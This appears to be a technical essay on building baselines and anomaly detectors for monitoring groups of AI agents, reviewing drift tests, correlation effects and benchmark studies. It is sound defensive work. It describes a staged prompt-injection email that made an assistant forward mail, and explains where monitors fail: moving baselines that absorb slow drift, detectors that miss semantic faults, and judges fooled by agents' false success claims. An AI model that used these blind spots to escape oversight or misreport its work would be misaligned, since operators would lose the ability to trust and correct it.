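Before running k-means, DBSCAN or an isolation forest on a log, someone has to decide what each row of data represents, which numbers describe it and which rows count as normal. In a group of agents, these choices determine whether a shared change in behaviour can be detected. They go out of date as the agents, their tools and their work change.

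### Choosing the unit

| Unit | What it can reveal | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Action | a forbidden command, a forty-minute query | anything that takes several steps |
| Run | a loop, a skipped check, an unusual cost | habits that build up across runs |
| Agent-hour | one agent that changes its activity or tools | whom the agent deals with |
| Pair-hour (two agents in one hour) | a loop or a rising error rate between two agents | changes spread thinly over many pairs |
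| Group-hour | a small shift shared by many agents | which agents changed, and changes that cancel out |

When the shop's analyst and checker get stuck in the loop of asking each other for confirmation, a table of agent-hours shows both agents as busy, which could mean that there is a lot of work. Only a table of pair-hours shows that the extra messages all run between these two.

The amount of data also differs. Over four weeks, a group of 100 agents produces 672 group-hours, 67,200 agent-hours and, across its 4,950 pairs, 3.3 million pair-hours. Most of the pair-hours will probably contain no messages.

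The log may not contain the data that some units require. Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of logging: the whole execution, single calls to models and tools, and communication between agents. Only the last records the data needed for pair-hours. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* distinguishes reconstructing a single request from monitoring changes in behaviour across many requests. For the latter, it recommends tracking message rates between agents, response times, error rates for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate.

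The time window needs as much thought as the unit. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated world of language-model agents, adds up all contacts over the whole simulation before it looks for communities, so a community can include agents that never existed at the same time. Shorter windows avoid this, but each holds fewer messages, so every feature becomes noisier.

### From a log to a graph

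Several group features describe a graph, which the analyst first has to build from the log. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this. Each agent or tool becomes a node, and each message or tool call becomes a directed edge labelled with its timestamp and content. The method builds one graph from the system's configuration, with every interaction the design allows, and a second from the trace, with the interactions that took place.

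One of their two test systems is an email assistant. A classifier agent assigns a priority to each incoming email, a summariser notifies the user of important ones, and a responder answers the rest. In one staged attack, an email with a link to a malicious website posed as a notice from the personnel department and asked the assistant to forward it to another address. The responder did so. In the graph, the attack follows the same path as a legitimate automatic reply, from the email listener to the classifier, the responder and the email sender, so a detector that looked only at paths would not have flagged it. The recipient's address revealed the attack, so a useful feature would be the share of outgoing emails that go to somebody other than the original sender.

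A baseline can also be so strict that it flags normal behaviour. He, Wu and colleagues considered treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as a potential attack, but concluded that this would cause too many false alarms. They instead use language models as judges and a library of attack paths that security experts review, so *SentinelAgent* has no statistical baseline. Its evidence is two case studies with staged attacks. Converting a log into a graph works equally well as the first step of a statistical method.

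### Features of the group

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Message rate | messages per hour, in total or per agent |
| Density | links in use, divided by the N(N − 1) possible links among N agents |
| Reciprocity | share of links that also run in the opposite direction |
| Entropy of tool use | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i |
| Text similarity | average cosine similarity of the embeddings over all pairs of texts |
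| Synchrony | average correlation between the hourly activity of two agents |
| Largest-cluster share | share of agents in the largest cluster of similar behaviour |

In the shop's normal run, the planner writes to the analyst, the analyst to the checker and the checker to the planner. Three of the six possible links are in use, so the density is 0.5. No link runs both ways, so the reciprocity is 0. In the loop, the planner writes to the analyst, and the analyst and the checker write to each other. The density is still 0.5, but the reciprocity rises to 0.67.

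The normal range of these features depends on the group. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, graphed who replied to whom during the first three and a half days of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Among 5,981 agents, the density was 0.0020 and the reciprocity was 0.197, compared with a reciprocity of 0.30 to 0.70 in some human networks. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a density of 0.011 for the same platform, more than five times as high.

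A difference in sample size could explain much of such a gap. The agents in Holtz's graph replied to 11.7 others on average. In a group of 100 agents, the same average would give a density of 0.12, sixty times as high. An operator whose group grows or shrinks should therefore track the average number of contacts per agent instead of the density, and shouldn't borrow a baseline from another system.

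Entropy measures how evenly the agents spread their calls over the tools. If half of the calls go to the sales database, a quarter to the file system and a quarter to email, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If the agents then gradually move their database queries to the backup, entropy rises to 2 bits at the halfway point, when four tools each get a quarter of the calls, and returns to 1.5 bits when the move is complete. The largest-cluster share also falls as the group splits and recovers once every agent has changed. Both features measure how concentrated behaviour is, so a baseline also has to record the behaviour itself, such as each tool's share of the calls.

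Entropy also depends on the amount of data. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, sampled Moltbook posts several times a day in April and May 2026 and computed the entropy of the words. In May, when the number of posts per sample varied, the correlation between entropy and sample size was 0.94. To equalise sample sizes, Kopteva then drew 703 words at random from the 200 most frequent words of every sample. On this measure, entropy fell from 6.30 bits in April to 6.14 in May. In the raw data, entropy fell slightly, but it rose slightly when Kopteva left out six sparse samples.

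Text similarity is easier to interpret together with the movement of the average text. Kopteva interprets rising similarity with little movement as a group becoming more uniform while staying on the same subjects, and a rise in both as a group moving together to new subjects. Neither pattern shows that the agents influenced one another, since a common news event could produce either.

Similar texts do not show that agents drew on the same source. In an experiment for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a small language model wrote groups of four reports, based on either one source or four. A program then replaced the explanations in the reports with stock text in one of two styles, leaving the estimates unchanged. A method that grouped the reports by similarity found 1.4 more clusters on average when the style varied, but only 0.04 more when there were four sources instead of one. Although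 this was an artificial stress test, the result is a reason to log what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

Averages can also hide exact copying. Holtz found that 34.1% of Moltbook messages were duplicates, often of a few widely repeated templates. But after he removed the duplicates, two messages shared an average of only 4% of their combined vocabulary. A monitor that removes duplicates before measuring similarity, as is common in text analysis, would discard the clearest sign of repetition.

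### Choosing the reference data

The simplest baseline is the agents' behaviour over a past period. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. Two weeks include only two Mondays, and four weeks may include only one month-end closing of the accounts, so some legitimate activity will look new. Nobody has checked the data from such a period for faults, either.

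The alternative is to build the baseline from a set of trusted runs. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a procedure for banks in which an agent's owners collect runs before it goes into service. These runs cover its documented tasks, including edge cases and hostile inputs. The highest-risk agents need at least 500 runs, and the lowest-risk agents need 50. The runs must not vary too much, and people must have judged the reasoning acceptable in at least 10% of them. The weakness of this approach is that test runs may differ from real work.

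An operator can also compare each agent with its *peers*, the other agents in the same role at the same time. This filters out the effect of anything that affects all of them, such as a public holiday, but it also hides any change they all make. For example, if every analyst starts to use the backup on the same day, none will stand out from its peers.

### Turning scores into flags

A common way to set the threshold is to take a quantile of the reference data's scores. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of 1,000 normal scores, ten of them lie above it. About 1% of future normal records will also exceed it, provided they resemble the reference data. With 672 group-hours, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the six or seven highest scores. That is too little data to set a threshold for a 0.1% rate, because fewer than one score would be expected to lie above it.

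If 20 of the 1,000 reference records come from an unnoticed loop and score higher than all the rest, the ten records above the threshold will all come from the loop. The detector will then miss about half of all similar loops and flag almost no normal records, so it will appear to work well. With only five loop records in the reference, the threshold would fall among the normal scores and the detector would flag every similar loop. Unwanted behaviour in the reference therefore does most harm when its share exceeds the operator's chosen false-alarm rate. This assumes that the loop still scores high, which masking can prevent even at smaller shares. One precaution is to cluster the reference data and have a person read samples from every cluster before the threshold is set.

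The reference scores must also come from the same kind of comparison as the live ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj compare the average embedding of 500 trusted runs with that of an agent's 100 most recent runs. If behaviour hasn't changed, the expected distance between these averages is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. Comparing two halves of the trusted runs, with 250 runs each, gives reference scores that are too low, because the expected distance is then proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. In their simulation, a threshold set this way for a 5% false-alarm rate flagged about 90% of normal agents.

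The error is so large because the embeddings have many dimensions. The simulated embeddings had 128, so the distance varies by only about 12.5% around its average. The 95th percentile of the shortcut's distances is therefore only about 1.2 times their average. The live distances average 1.5 times the shortcut's average, so nearly all of them exceed the threshold. Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the trusted runs corrects the error.

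Narayanan and Nagaraj use two thresholds, the second 1.5 times the first. An agent that scores above the first goes to a human reviewer. It is taken out of service if it scores above the second, or if nobody resolves the lower flag in time. In their simulation of 17 agents, all ten normal agents passed and all seven altered ones exceeded the second threshold. But the altered agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the first threshold, so the result is little evidence of how well the method detects small changes.

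### When a hundred agents shift together

A group baseline should detect small shared changes better than monitoring each agent separately. Suppose that 100 agents each start to send slightly more messages, by half of one agent's standard deviation. For any single agent, that shift is far below a threshold of three standard deviations. But if the agents vary independently, their average has a standard deviation a tenth as large as a single agent's, because √100 = 10. The average therefore shifts by 0.5/0.1, or 5, of its own standard deviations, and the group-hour stands out clearly.

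Agents that vary together spoil this calculation. If σ is the standard deviation of one agent and ρ the average correlation between two agents, the variance of the average over N agents is

Var = σ² [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second does not. For ρ = 0.1 and N = 100, the variance is 0.109σ² and the standard deviation is 0.33σ, so the same shift is only 1.5 standard deviations. The group tells the operator as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents would, in this case about nine. Other correlations give the following results:

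| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent agents | Standard deviation of the average | Size of the shift, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10σ | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.14σ | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.33σ | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.71σ | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.95σ | 0.5 |

More agents would hardly help. With ρ = 0.1, even an infinite number of them would raise z only to 1.6.

Agents built on the same language model are likely to be correlated, as in the monoculture collapse that Reid and colleagues describe. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how strongly such errors correlate, using 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies gave about as much information as 1.1 independent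 ones. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591.

Other measurements of correlation vary widely. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented trading situations and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was so correlated across models that averaging over any number of them would leave about half of a single model's variance. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, infers a correlation of at most about 0.06 in its experiment with groups of four.

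Sources also disagree about whether using a variety of models lowers the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider. All these studies measured errors or trades, not hourly message counts, so operators have to measure the correlation in message counts from their own logs.

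They can do so without estimating ρ, by calculating the standard deviation of the group average directly from past group-hours. Deriving it from single agents on the assumption that they are independent would cause many false alarms. With ρ = 0.1, a threshold of three standard deviations calculated that way would be 0.3σ, and the average would cross it in about 36% of normal hours.

The operator can recover some of the lost sensitivity. If the agents vary together because they share a workload, the operator can score messages per customer request instead of the raw message count. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that this can work if the correction covers every shared cause. When they compared each answer with the model's average for the same question in the same run of the experiment, the correlation between copies was between −0.01 and 0.03. When they used the average for the question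 across all runs, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because some runs had used a different version of the prompt. The operator can also average over time. If the shift lasts and the hours are independent, an average over 11 hours brings z back to 5.

Correlation between agents is also worth monitoring. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents that saw the current recommendations of others departed from their independent judgement. They did so by four to nine times as much as people had in an earlier experiment, although the tasks differed. If agents that used to work separately begin to influence one another in this way, ρ rises. An increase from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the standard deviation of the group average from 0.33σ to 0.55σ. The average itself may not change, so the baseline should include the normal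 level of synchrony as well as the normal level of activity.

### Why normal behaviour drifts

A new model, prompt, tool or workload can change what is normal. AWS distinguishes *data drift*, a change in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in how the system responds to the same inputs. The Christmas rush at the shop would be data drift, and a new prompt for the analyst would cause concept drift.

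Operators know when they change a prompt, but the company that provides the model may change it without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an apparent case, found while measuring how strongly one kind of preference affected another in agents that adapt to a model's feedback. In May 2026, the strength averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. In June, with the same protocol and version name, it was zero in all eight. The authors could find no plausible explanation other than an unannounced update, though they stress that this is a single case.

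Smaller differences need more caution. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual study in which a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a possible sign of a silent change. But a language model's output also varies from one request to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which outputs from the same version of a model disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A test for drift therefore needs a control that compares the old system with itself.

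Agents might also drift without any change to the system, as their conversations and memories grow. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from a simulation, not logs of real agents.

### Testing for drift

One family of tests measures the distance between the reference distribution and a recent one. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If a feature follows a bell curve and shifts by half a standard deviation, the gap is 0.20. With 100 independent records in each period, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 about once in twenty comparisons, so the shift would be barely detectable. Records from 100 correlated agents in a single hour contain less information than 100 independent records, so the usual threshold would give too many false alarms.

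For categories such as tools, a common measure is the *population stability index*,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the reference share of category i and qᵢ its recent share. If the database's share of the calls falls from 50% to 30% and the file system's rises from 25% to 45%, the index is 0.22. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate shift. If the agents start to use a backup that had no calls in the reference period, the index is infinite, so analysts either add a small constant to every share or report new tools separately.

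Narayanan and Nagaraj object that such tests usually measure only outputs. An agent might approve 73% of credit applications both before and after a change, but for different reasons. They therefore compare embeddings of the agent's written reasoning, although they concede that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

*Change-point tests* look for the time at which a series changed. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

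Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the deviation of hour t from the baseline, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. For the 100 agents with a correlation of 0.1, zₜ averages 1.5 after the shift. With k = 0.75 and h = 5, the alarm comes after about seven hours on average, and false alarms occur about once every 9,000 hours, or roughly once a year.

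That rate assumes that each hour is independent of the others. Kopteva found that measurements of Moltbook's texts stayed partly correlated for several hours, and Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that thresholds based on this assumption can be too optimistic for live data. An operator can allow for the correlation by calibrating on whole days of past data instead of shuffled hours.

Another option is to give every version of the system the same fixed set of requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. A reviewer can then inspect those requests, though a difference may be an improvement rather than a fault. The measure misses changes to an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. A fixed set of requests also does not reproduce the interactions of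 a live group unless the whole group handles them together.

### Frozen and moving baselines

When normal behaviour drifts, the operator has to decide whether to update the baseline. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends moving windows, updated weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones.

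A moving baseline can absorb the change the operator wants to find. Suppose a group's daily message count rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day. A frozen baseline flags the rise after about 30 days, when the total shift reaches three standard deviations. If the baseline is instead a moving window of the previous 28 days, its average stays 1.45 standard deviations behind the current count. The trend also inflates the window's standard deviation, so the daily score settles at about 1.1. With a seven-day window, it settles at 0.4. Neither window would raise an alarm, even if the count kept rising for a year.

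Sudden changes also stop triggering the alarm if nobody responds in time. When the count jumps by five standard deviations and stays there, the 28-day baseline gives a score of 5.0 on the first day, 3.5 on the second and 2.8 on the third. With a threshold of three, the alarm stops after two days, even though the behaviour continues. The operator can prevent this by keeping flagged days out of the window until someone has reviewed them.

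One compromise is to keep a separate baseline for each version of the system. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent when its model changes, discard its baseline and build a new one from fresh test runs. They would also store a digital fingerprint of each approved prompt, check the prompt in use against it at every call, and stop the agent if the prompt has an unapproved edit.

Versioning a baseline is harder for a group of agents. If each of 100 agents gets a new prompt or tool once a year, the group changes about twice a week, and no version lasts long enough for a baseline of two to four weeks. A workable alternative may be to version baselines by role and rebuild the group's baseline only after major changes. Versioning also fails when a provider changes a model without renaming it, as apparently happened with GPT-4o. Running a fixed set of test requests every day could reveal such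 a change.

Another compromise is to score each day against both a frozen reference and a moving window. The combination is more informative than either score alone:

| Moving window | Frozen reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | a sudden change |
| passes | flags | a slow drift, or an older change that the window has absorbed |
| flags | passes | a return to the original behaviour, for instance after an update was withdrawn |
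| passes | passes | no change that these features can show |

After a year of legitimate changes, the frozen reference will flag every day, and the second row will no longer be informative. The operator then has to replace the reference, which is when a human review is most useful. The reviewer can check whether the change coincides with a known update, cluster the recent records and read samples from each cluster, as for a first baseline. If the shop's agents have moved to the backup by then, approving the new reference without asking why would make the workaround part of the baseline. Keeping the old references lets the operator find and reverse such a mistake.

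## Experiments with standard detectors on labelled agent traces

Two studies have tested standard detectors on labelled traces from groups of agents, and their results seem to conflict. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on whole runs of two assistants, and an isolation forest classified 89% of one assistant's runs correctly. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on single actions of puzzle-solving agents, and an isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.54, only slightly better than guessing.

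### Whole runs of two assistants

Pathak and colleagues collected two datasets. The larger comes from a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools, in which an orchestrator passes each request to a market-data agent or a web-search agent. The smaller comes from a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools. To get varied behaviour, the researchers changed the request, the language model and the system prompt (an agent's standing instructions), which ranged from vague to strict.

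They labelled a run as anomalous if it met at least one of three criteria:

- *Path deviation*: the run departed from the path of agents and tools that an expert had laid down for that request.
- *Cycle*: the run used any agent or tool more than once.
- *Error*: a span in the trace recorded an error.

The paper reports 4,275 stock-market runs, but its counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. Multiplying the 525 requests by the three types of system prompt and the three language models also gives 4,725, so the stated total probably has two digits swapped.

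Each run became a vector of 16 features, which covered tokens, durations, prompts, the model, and the path (for example the number of steps, tools and agents). K-means flagged runs in small or sparse clusters. The researchers used the isolation forest as a one-class detector, along with *support vector data description* (SVDD), which encloses the normal data in as small a sphere as possible and flags whatever lies outside. XGBoost, a supervised method, builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. On the stock-market test set, the results were:

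| Detector | Fitted to | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | unlabelled runs | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | normal runs | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 23% |
| SVDD | normal runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 3% |
| XGBoost | labelled runs of both kinds | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

The paper does not report false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from the other columns, since the test set had 438 anomalous runs and about 271 normal ones. All four detectors found nearly the same share of the anomalies, but k-means flagged 84 normal runs, the isolation forest 63, SVDD nine and XGBoost one. SVDD lost this advantage on the writing assistant, where it flagged 12 of about 49 normal runs, compared with eight for the isolation forest, and the two had almost the same accuracy (0.90 and 0.89).

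Several features of the experiment make these figures look better than an operator could expect. Anomalies make up 62% of the stock-market runs, so flagging every run would give an accuracy of 0.62. Precision would be much lower in a system where anomalies are rare. The researchers also tuned the detectors' settings on labelled runs. With its tuned settings, K-means flagged 502 of 709 test runs (71%), although its rule was to flag small or sparse clusters. An operator without labels would have had no reason to choose those settings.

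The features also nearly determine the cycle label. If a run has more steps than distinct steps, it has repeated a step, and both counts are among the path features. About half of the anomalous stock-market runs have this label. When Pathak and colleagues analysed which features XGBoost and SVDD relied on, path features ranked highest. To some extent, the detectors reproduced the labelling rule, which a one-line script could have applied. The rule is also strict, since comparing two shares might legitimately require using the price tool twice.

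XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed runs tended to follow short deviating paths without a cycle or an error, so their feature values were ordinary, like those of the shop's runs that query the backup. They do not report how many short deviating runs the test set contained, so the detectors may have missed a large share of them.

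They also argue that XGBoost and SVDD did better than the agreement between their two human labellers, but they compare the detectors' accuracy with the labellers' *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts chance agreement. Measured by kappa, XGBoost's agreement with the stock-market labels is about 0.96, slightly below the labellers' 0.976.

### Single actions in puzzle rooms

*MAADBench* gets its labels from an answer key. A program generates "escape rooms" containing one to four puzzles, and since it creates the puzzles, it knows the correct result of every action. In one example, the room contains two notes and two thermometers. The agents have to do the following:

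1. An observer picks the note whose two short computer programs both run. The other note has a bracket error.
2. A clue solver works out the programs' result, 16, adds 1,000,000 as the rules require, and infers from a hint that the unit is kelvin.
3. The observer picks the thermometer that reads 88 °C. The other reads −218 °C in a comfortable room, so it must be broken.
4. An item manager adds 1,000,016 to 88 and gets 1,000,104, because a difference of one kelvin equals a difference of one degree Celsius.
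5. The observer checks whether the puzzle has been solved.

In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses the order of four puzzles, and solving one can lock another permanently. In some versions, the agents can call a tool to convert units. After each action, a script compares the agent's output with the stored answer and labels the action a success or a failure. New labels therefore cost nothing, and the dataset of 5,200 runs by five language models cost $394 in model fees.

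The labels make some failures hard to detect. If the clue solver passes on a wrong number and the item manager adds it correctly, the script labels both actions as failures, but a detector that examined only the addition would find nothing wrong.

Ma and colleagues tested 25 methods, not including k-means or DBSCAN, on 17,180 actions, of which 19.7% were anomalous. Conventional detectors received about a dozen numbers on tokens and durations, plus a 384-number embedding of everything the agents had written up to that point. Only about 3% of the isolation forest's splits would initially use a token count or a duration, so the forest mainly used the text.

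The table shows some of the results. *K-nearest neighbours* scores a point by its distance to the points closest to it. *Local outlier factor* compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. DOMINANT is a neural network that learns to reconstruct graphs of normal interactions and flags what it reconstructs badly. DeepSAD is a neural method related to SVDD that also learns from a few labelled anomalies.

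| Method | Labels used | AUROC, all actions together | AUROC, average within action types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | none | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| K-nearest neighbours | none | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | none | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| One-class SVM | normal actions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| DOMINANT | normal actions | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| DeepSAD | 5% of anomalies | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | all | 0.88 | 0.78 |

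The two columns differ because some types of action fail much more often than others. The agents got the final reading wrong in 43% of cases, but misjudged whether the puzzle was solved in only 0.5%. A detector can therefore score well on all actions together just by recognising an action's type. If the five steps listed above were equally common, ranking actions only by their type's failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.8. Only three of the 25 methods clearly exceed that, and all three are fully supervised.

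DOMINANT has the best result of any method fitted without examples of failure, but its average within action types is below 0.5. It appears to have learned which steps are error-prone, which an operator would already know, but not which of those steps went wrong. The isolation forest performs close to chance on both measures.

### Planning, first errors and different models

Planning errors were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 over all methods. A planning error can look like a reasonable choice but make the room unsolvable two moves later. XGBoost still reached 0.87 and DeepSAD 0.85, but language models that judged the actions without examples scored between 0.19 and 0.36, so they tended to rate wrong choices as more normal than right ones.

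XGBoost may have done well partly because it was tested on rooms that were also in its training data. Every language model played the same rooms, and Ma and colleagues split the actions at random between the training and test sets. A classifier could therefore learn that a particular choice in a particular room leads to a dead end. Pathak and colleagues also don't describe any step to keep all runs of the same request in the same set.

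Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, trained XGBoost to recognise runs in which a customer-service agent claimed a success it had not achieved. AUROC was 0.94 with a random split, but 0.83 when no task appeared in both the training and the test data.

Ma and colleagues also examined puzzles in which several actions failed. They set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many actions as there were anomalies, which means that random flagging would have a recall of about 0.20. Recall on these chains of errors was:

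| Method | First error | Middle errors | Last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 25 methods | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Isolation forest | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

An operator would most like to catch the first error, because later ones often follow from it. XGBoost needed thousands of labels but found the first error no more often than the isolation forest did. The isolation forest almost never flagged the last error, probably because this is often the final reading, where a wrong number looks much like a right one.

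The agents' language model also affected the results. DeepSeek-R1 picked the right clue in only 46% of cases, while the other four models did so in at least 97%. In planning, however, DeepSeek-R1 made no errors, while GPT-5.4 chose wrongly in 34% of cases. A baseline of normal behaviour for one model would therefore describe another poorly. The AUROC of one language-model judge varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model had produced the actions. Methods trained on labelled anomalies were more stable, but their training data included actions by all five models.

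### Why the two studies disagree

Comparing accuracy with AUROC could explain at most part of the apparent contradiction, because the two studies' results also differ on *balanced accuracy*. This metric is the average of recall and the share of normal cases that a detector does not flag, and guessing gives 0.5. The isolation forest scores 0.87 on the stock-market runs and 0.56 on the puzzle actions, while XGBoost scores 0.98 and 0.75.

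Clean training data does not explain the difference in results either. Pathak and colleagues fitted the isolation forest only to normal runs, whereas Ma and colleagues fitted theirs to data that contained anomalies. But Ma and colleagues also tested detectors fitted only to normal actions. One of these, DeepSVDD, is a neural version of the method that did well on the stock-market runs, and its AUROC was 0.59.

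A third possibility is that whole runs are easier to classify than single steps because they offer more evidence. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested an isolation forest on 1,000 normal runs and 836 altered ones, in which a language model had inserted one to three plausible but misplaced steps. The forest's precision in finding the altered runs was 0.43, below the 0.46 that flagging every run would have given, so using whole runs is evidently not enough by itself for reliable detection.

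The choice of features probably contributed to that failure. Advani averaged the embeddings of all steps in a run, which dilutes the effect of a single odd step. In the published examples, the altered runs were also longer than the originals. The average, a vector of 384 or more numbers, does not record length, so a simple count of steps might have revealed something it missed.

The kind of fault explains much more. A *structural* fault changes the shape of a run, such as the number, order or duration of its steps, while a *semantic* fault makes the content wrong without changing the shape. All three of Pathak and colleagues' labelling criteria concern structure. Their list of silent failures also includes context lost between agents and answers that omit requested information, but the labels cover neither. In the puzzle rooms, by contrast, most failures are wrong choices or wrong numbers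 in an otherwise ordinary sequence of steps.

We can't tell from these two studies alone whether the results depend on the kind of fault or on how the labels were made, because labels based on the path capture structural faults and labels based on an answer key mostly capture semantic ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) avoids this problem by applying one monitor to several kinds of fault, all injected into live agent runs. The monitor learns from healthy runs and raises an alarm when later steps become hard to predict. Across nine sets of runs, it detected between 48% and 100% of loops, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document.

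The same monitor also caught 66% to 86% of the agents that wandered off their task in four of the five sets with this fault, so a fault does not have to be structural to be detected. Wandering off changes what an agent writes over many steps, which changes the text embedding. Detection seems to depend on whether a fault changes a feature that the detector measures, and a structural fault does so more reliably than a wrong fact does.

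The way researchers make labels can still determine which method scores higher. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that used the words of one turn at a time. Both had to find the first faulty turn in 163 failed runs, and both were right in 50.3% of them. This tie depended on the mix of failures, because the classifier did better on errors that researchers had injected (65.7% against 48.1%) and worse on failures that the agents had produced themselves (20.0% against 54.5%).

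Injected and natural failures in that test also came from different kinds of task, which accounts for some of the gap. Xu and Gao give clearer evidence that injecting errors can create a shortcut for detectors. In a set of runs from an agent in a text-based game, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time without using the text of any step. Neither Pathak and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues injected errors, so this shortcut does not affect their results, but the cycle label gives the stock-market detectors a similar shortcut.

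### Language models as judges

An operator can have a language model read the log and judge whether something went wrong, instead of fitting a detector. This should help with semantic faults, since the model can use the meaning of the text. In practice, the results depend heavily on the type of fault and how the operator sets up the judge.

On *MAADBench*, four versions of the open model Gemma 4 had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60 without examples, and 0.57 to 0.63 when the prompt included three normal and three anomalous cases. The largest version took 6.2 hours to run on a high-end graphics processor, while the conventional detectors took minutes, a difference that Ma and colleagues put at about a hundredfold. The largest version did better against the conventional detectors within action types, where it averaged 0.71 with examples, about level with DeepSAD, which had learned from labelled data.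 The test did not include a frontier model as a judge, so more capable models might do better.

Judges did much better on the misplaced steps in *Trajectory Guard*, where four language models achieved F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between 0.81 and 0.95, compared with 0.53 for the isolation forest. The models took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per run, while the isolation forest took less than a thousandth of a second. The misplaced steps were fairly easy to spot by reading them. For instance, one telecoms request suddenly included a search for new applications to download. In the puzzle rooms, by contrast, a judge would have to redo the calculation.

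False claims of success are harder for judges to detect. In the customer-service runs, Advani compared the agent's claims with the state of the database, and found that none of five judge models had an AUROC above 0.65 with any prompt. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages, and giving them the full task specification did not help. XGBoost, using only word frequencies, reached 0.83, but it had learned from labelled false successes. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell to 0.67.

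Advani also reports that when each flagged 10% of runs, XGBoost caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These figures are not comparable, because the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in XGBoost's test but almost half of those in the judge's. If nearly half of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge can catch little more than a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. The difference in AUROC is better evidence, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

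*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much the set-up matters. A program inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A model with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often, so it did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

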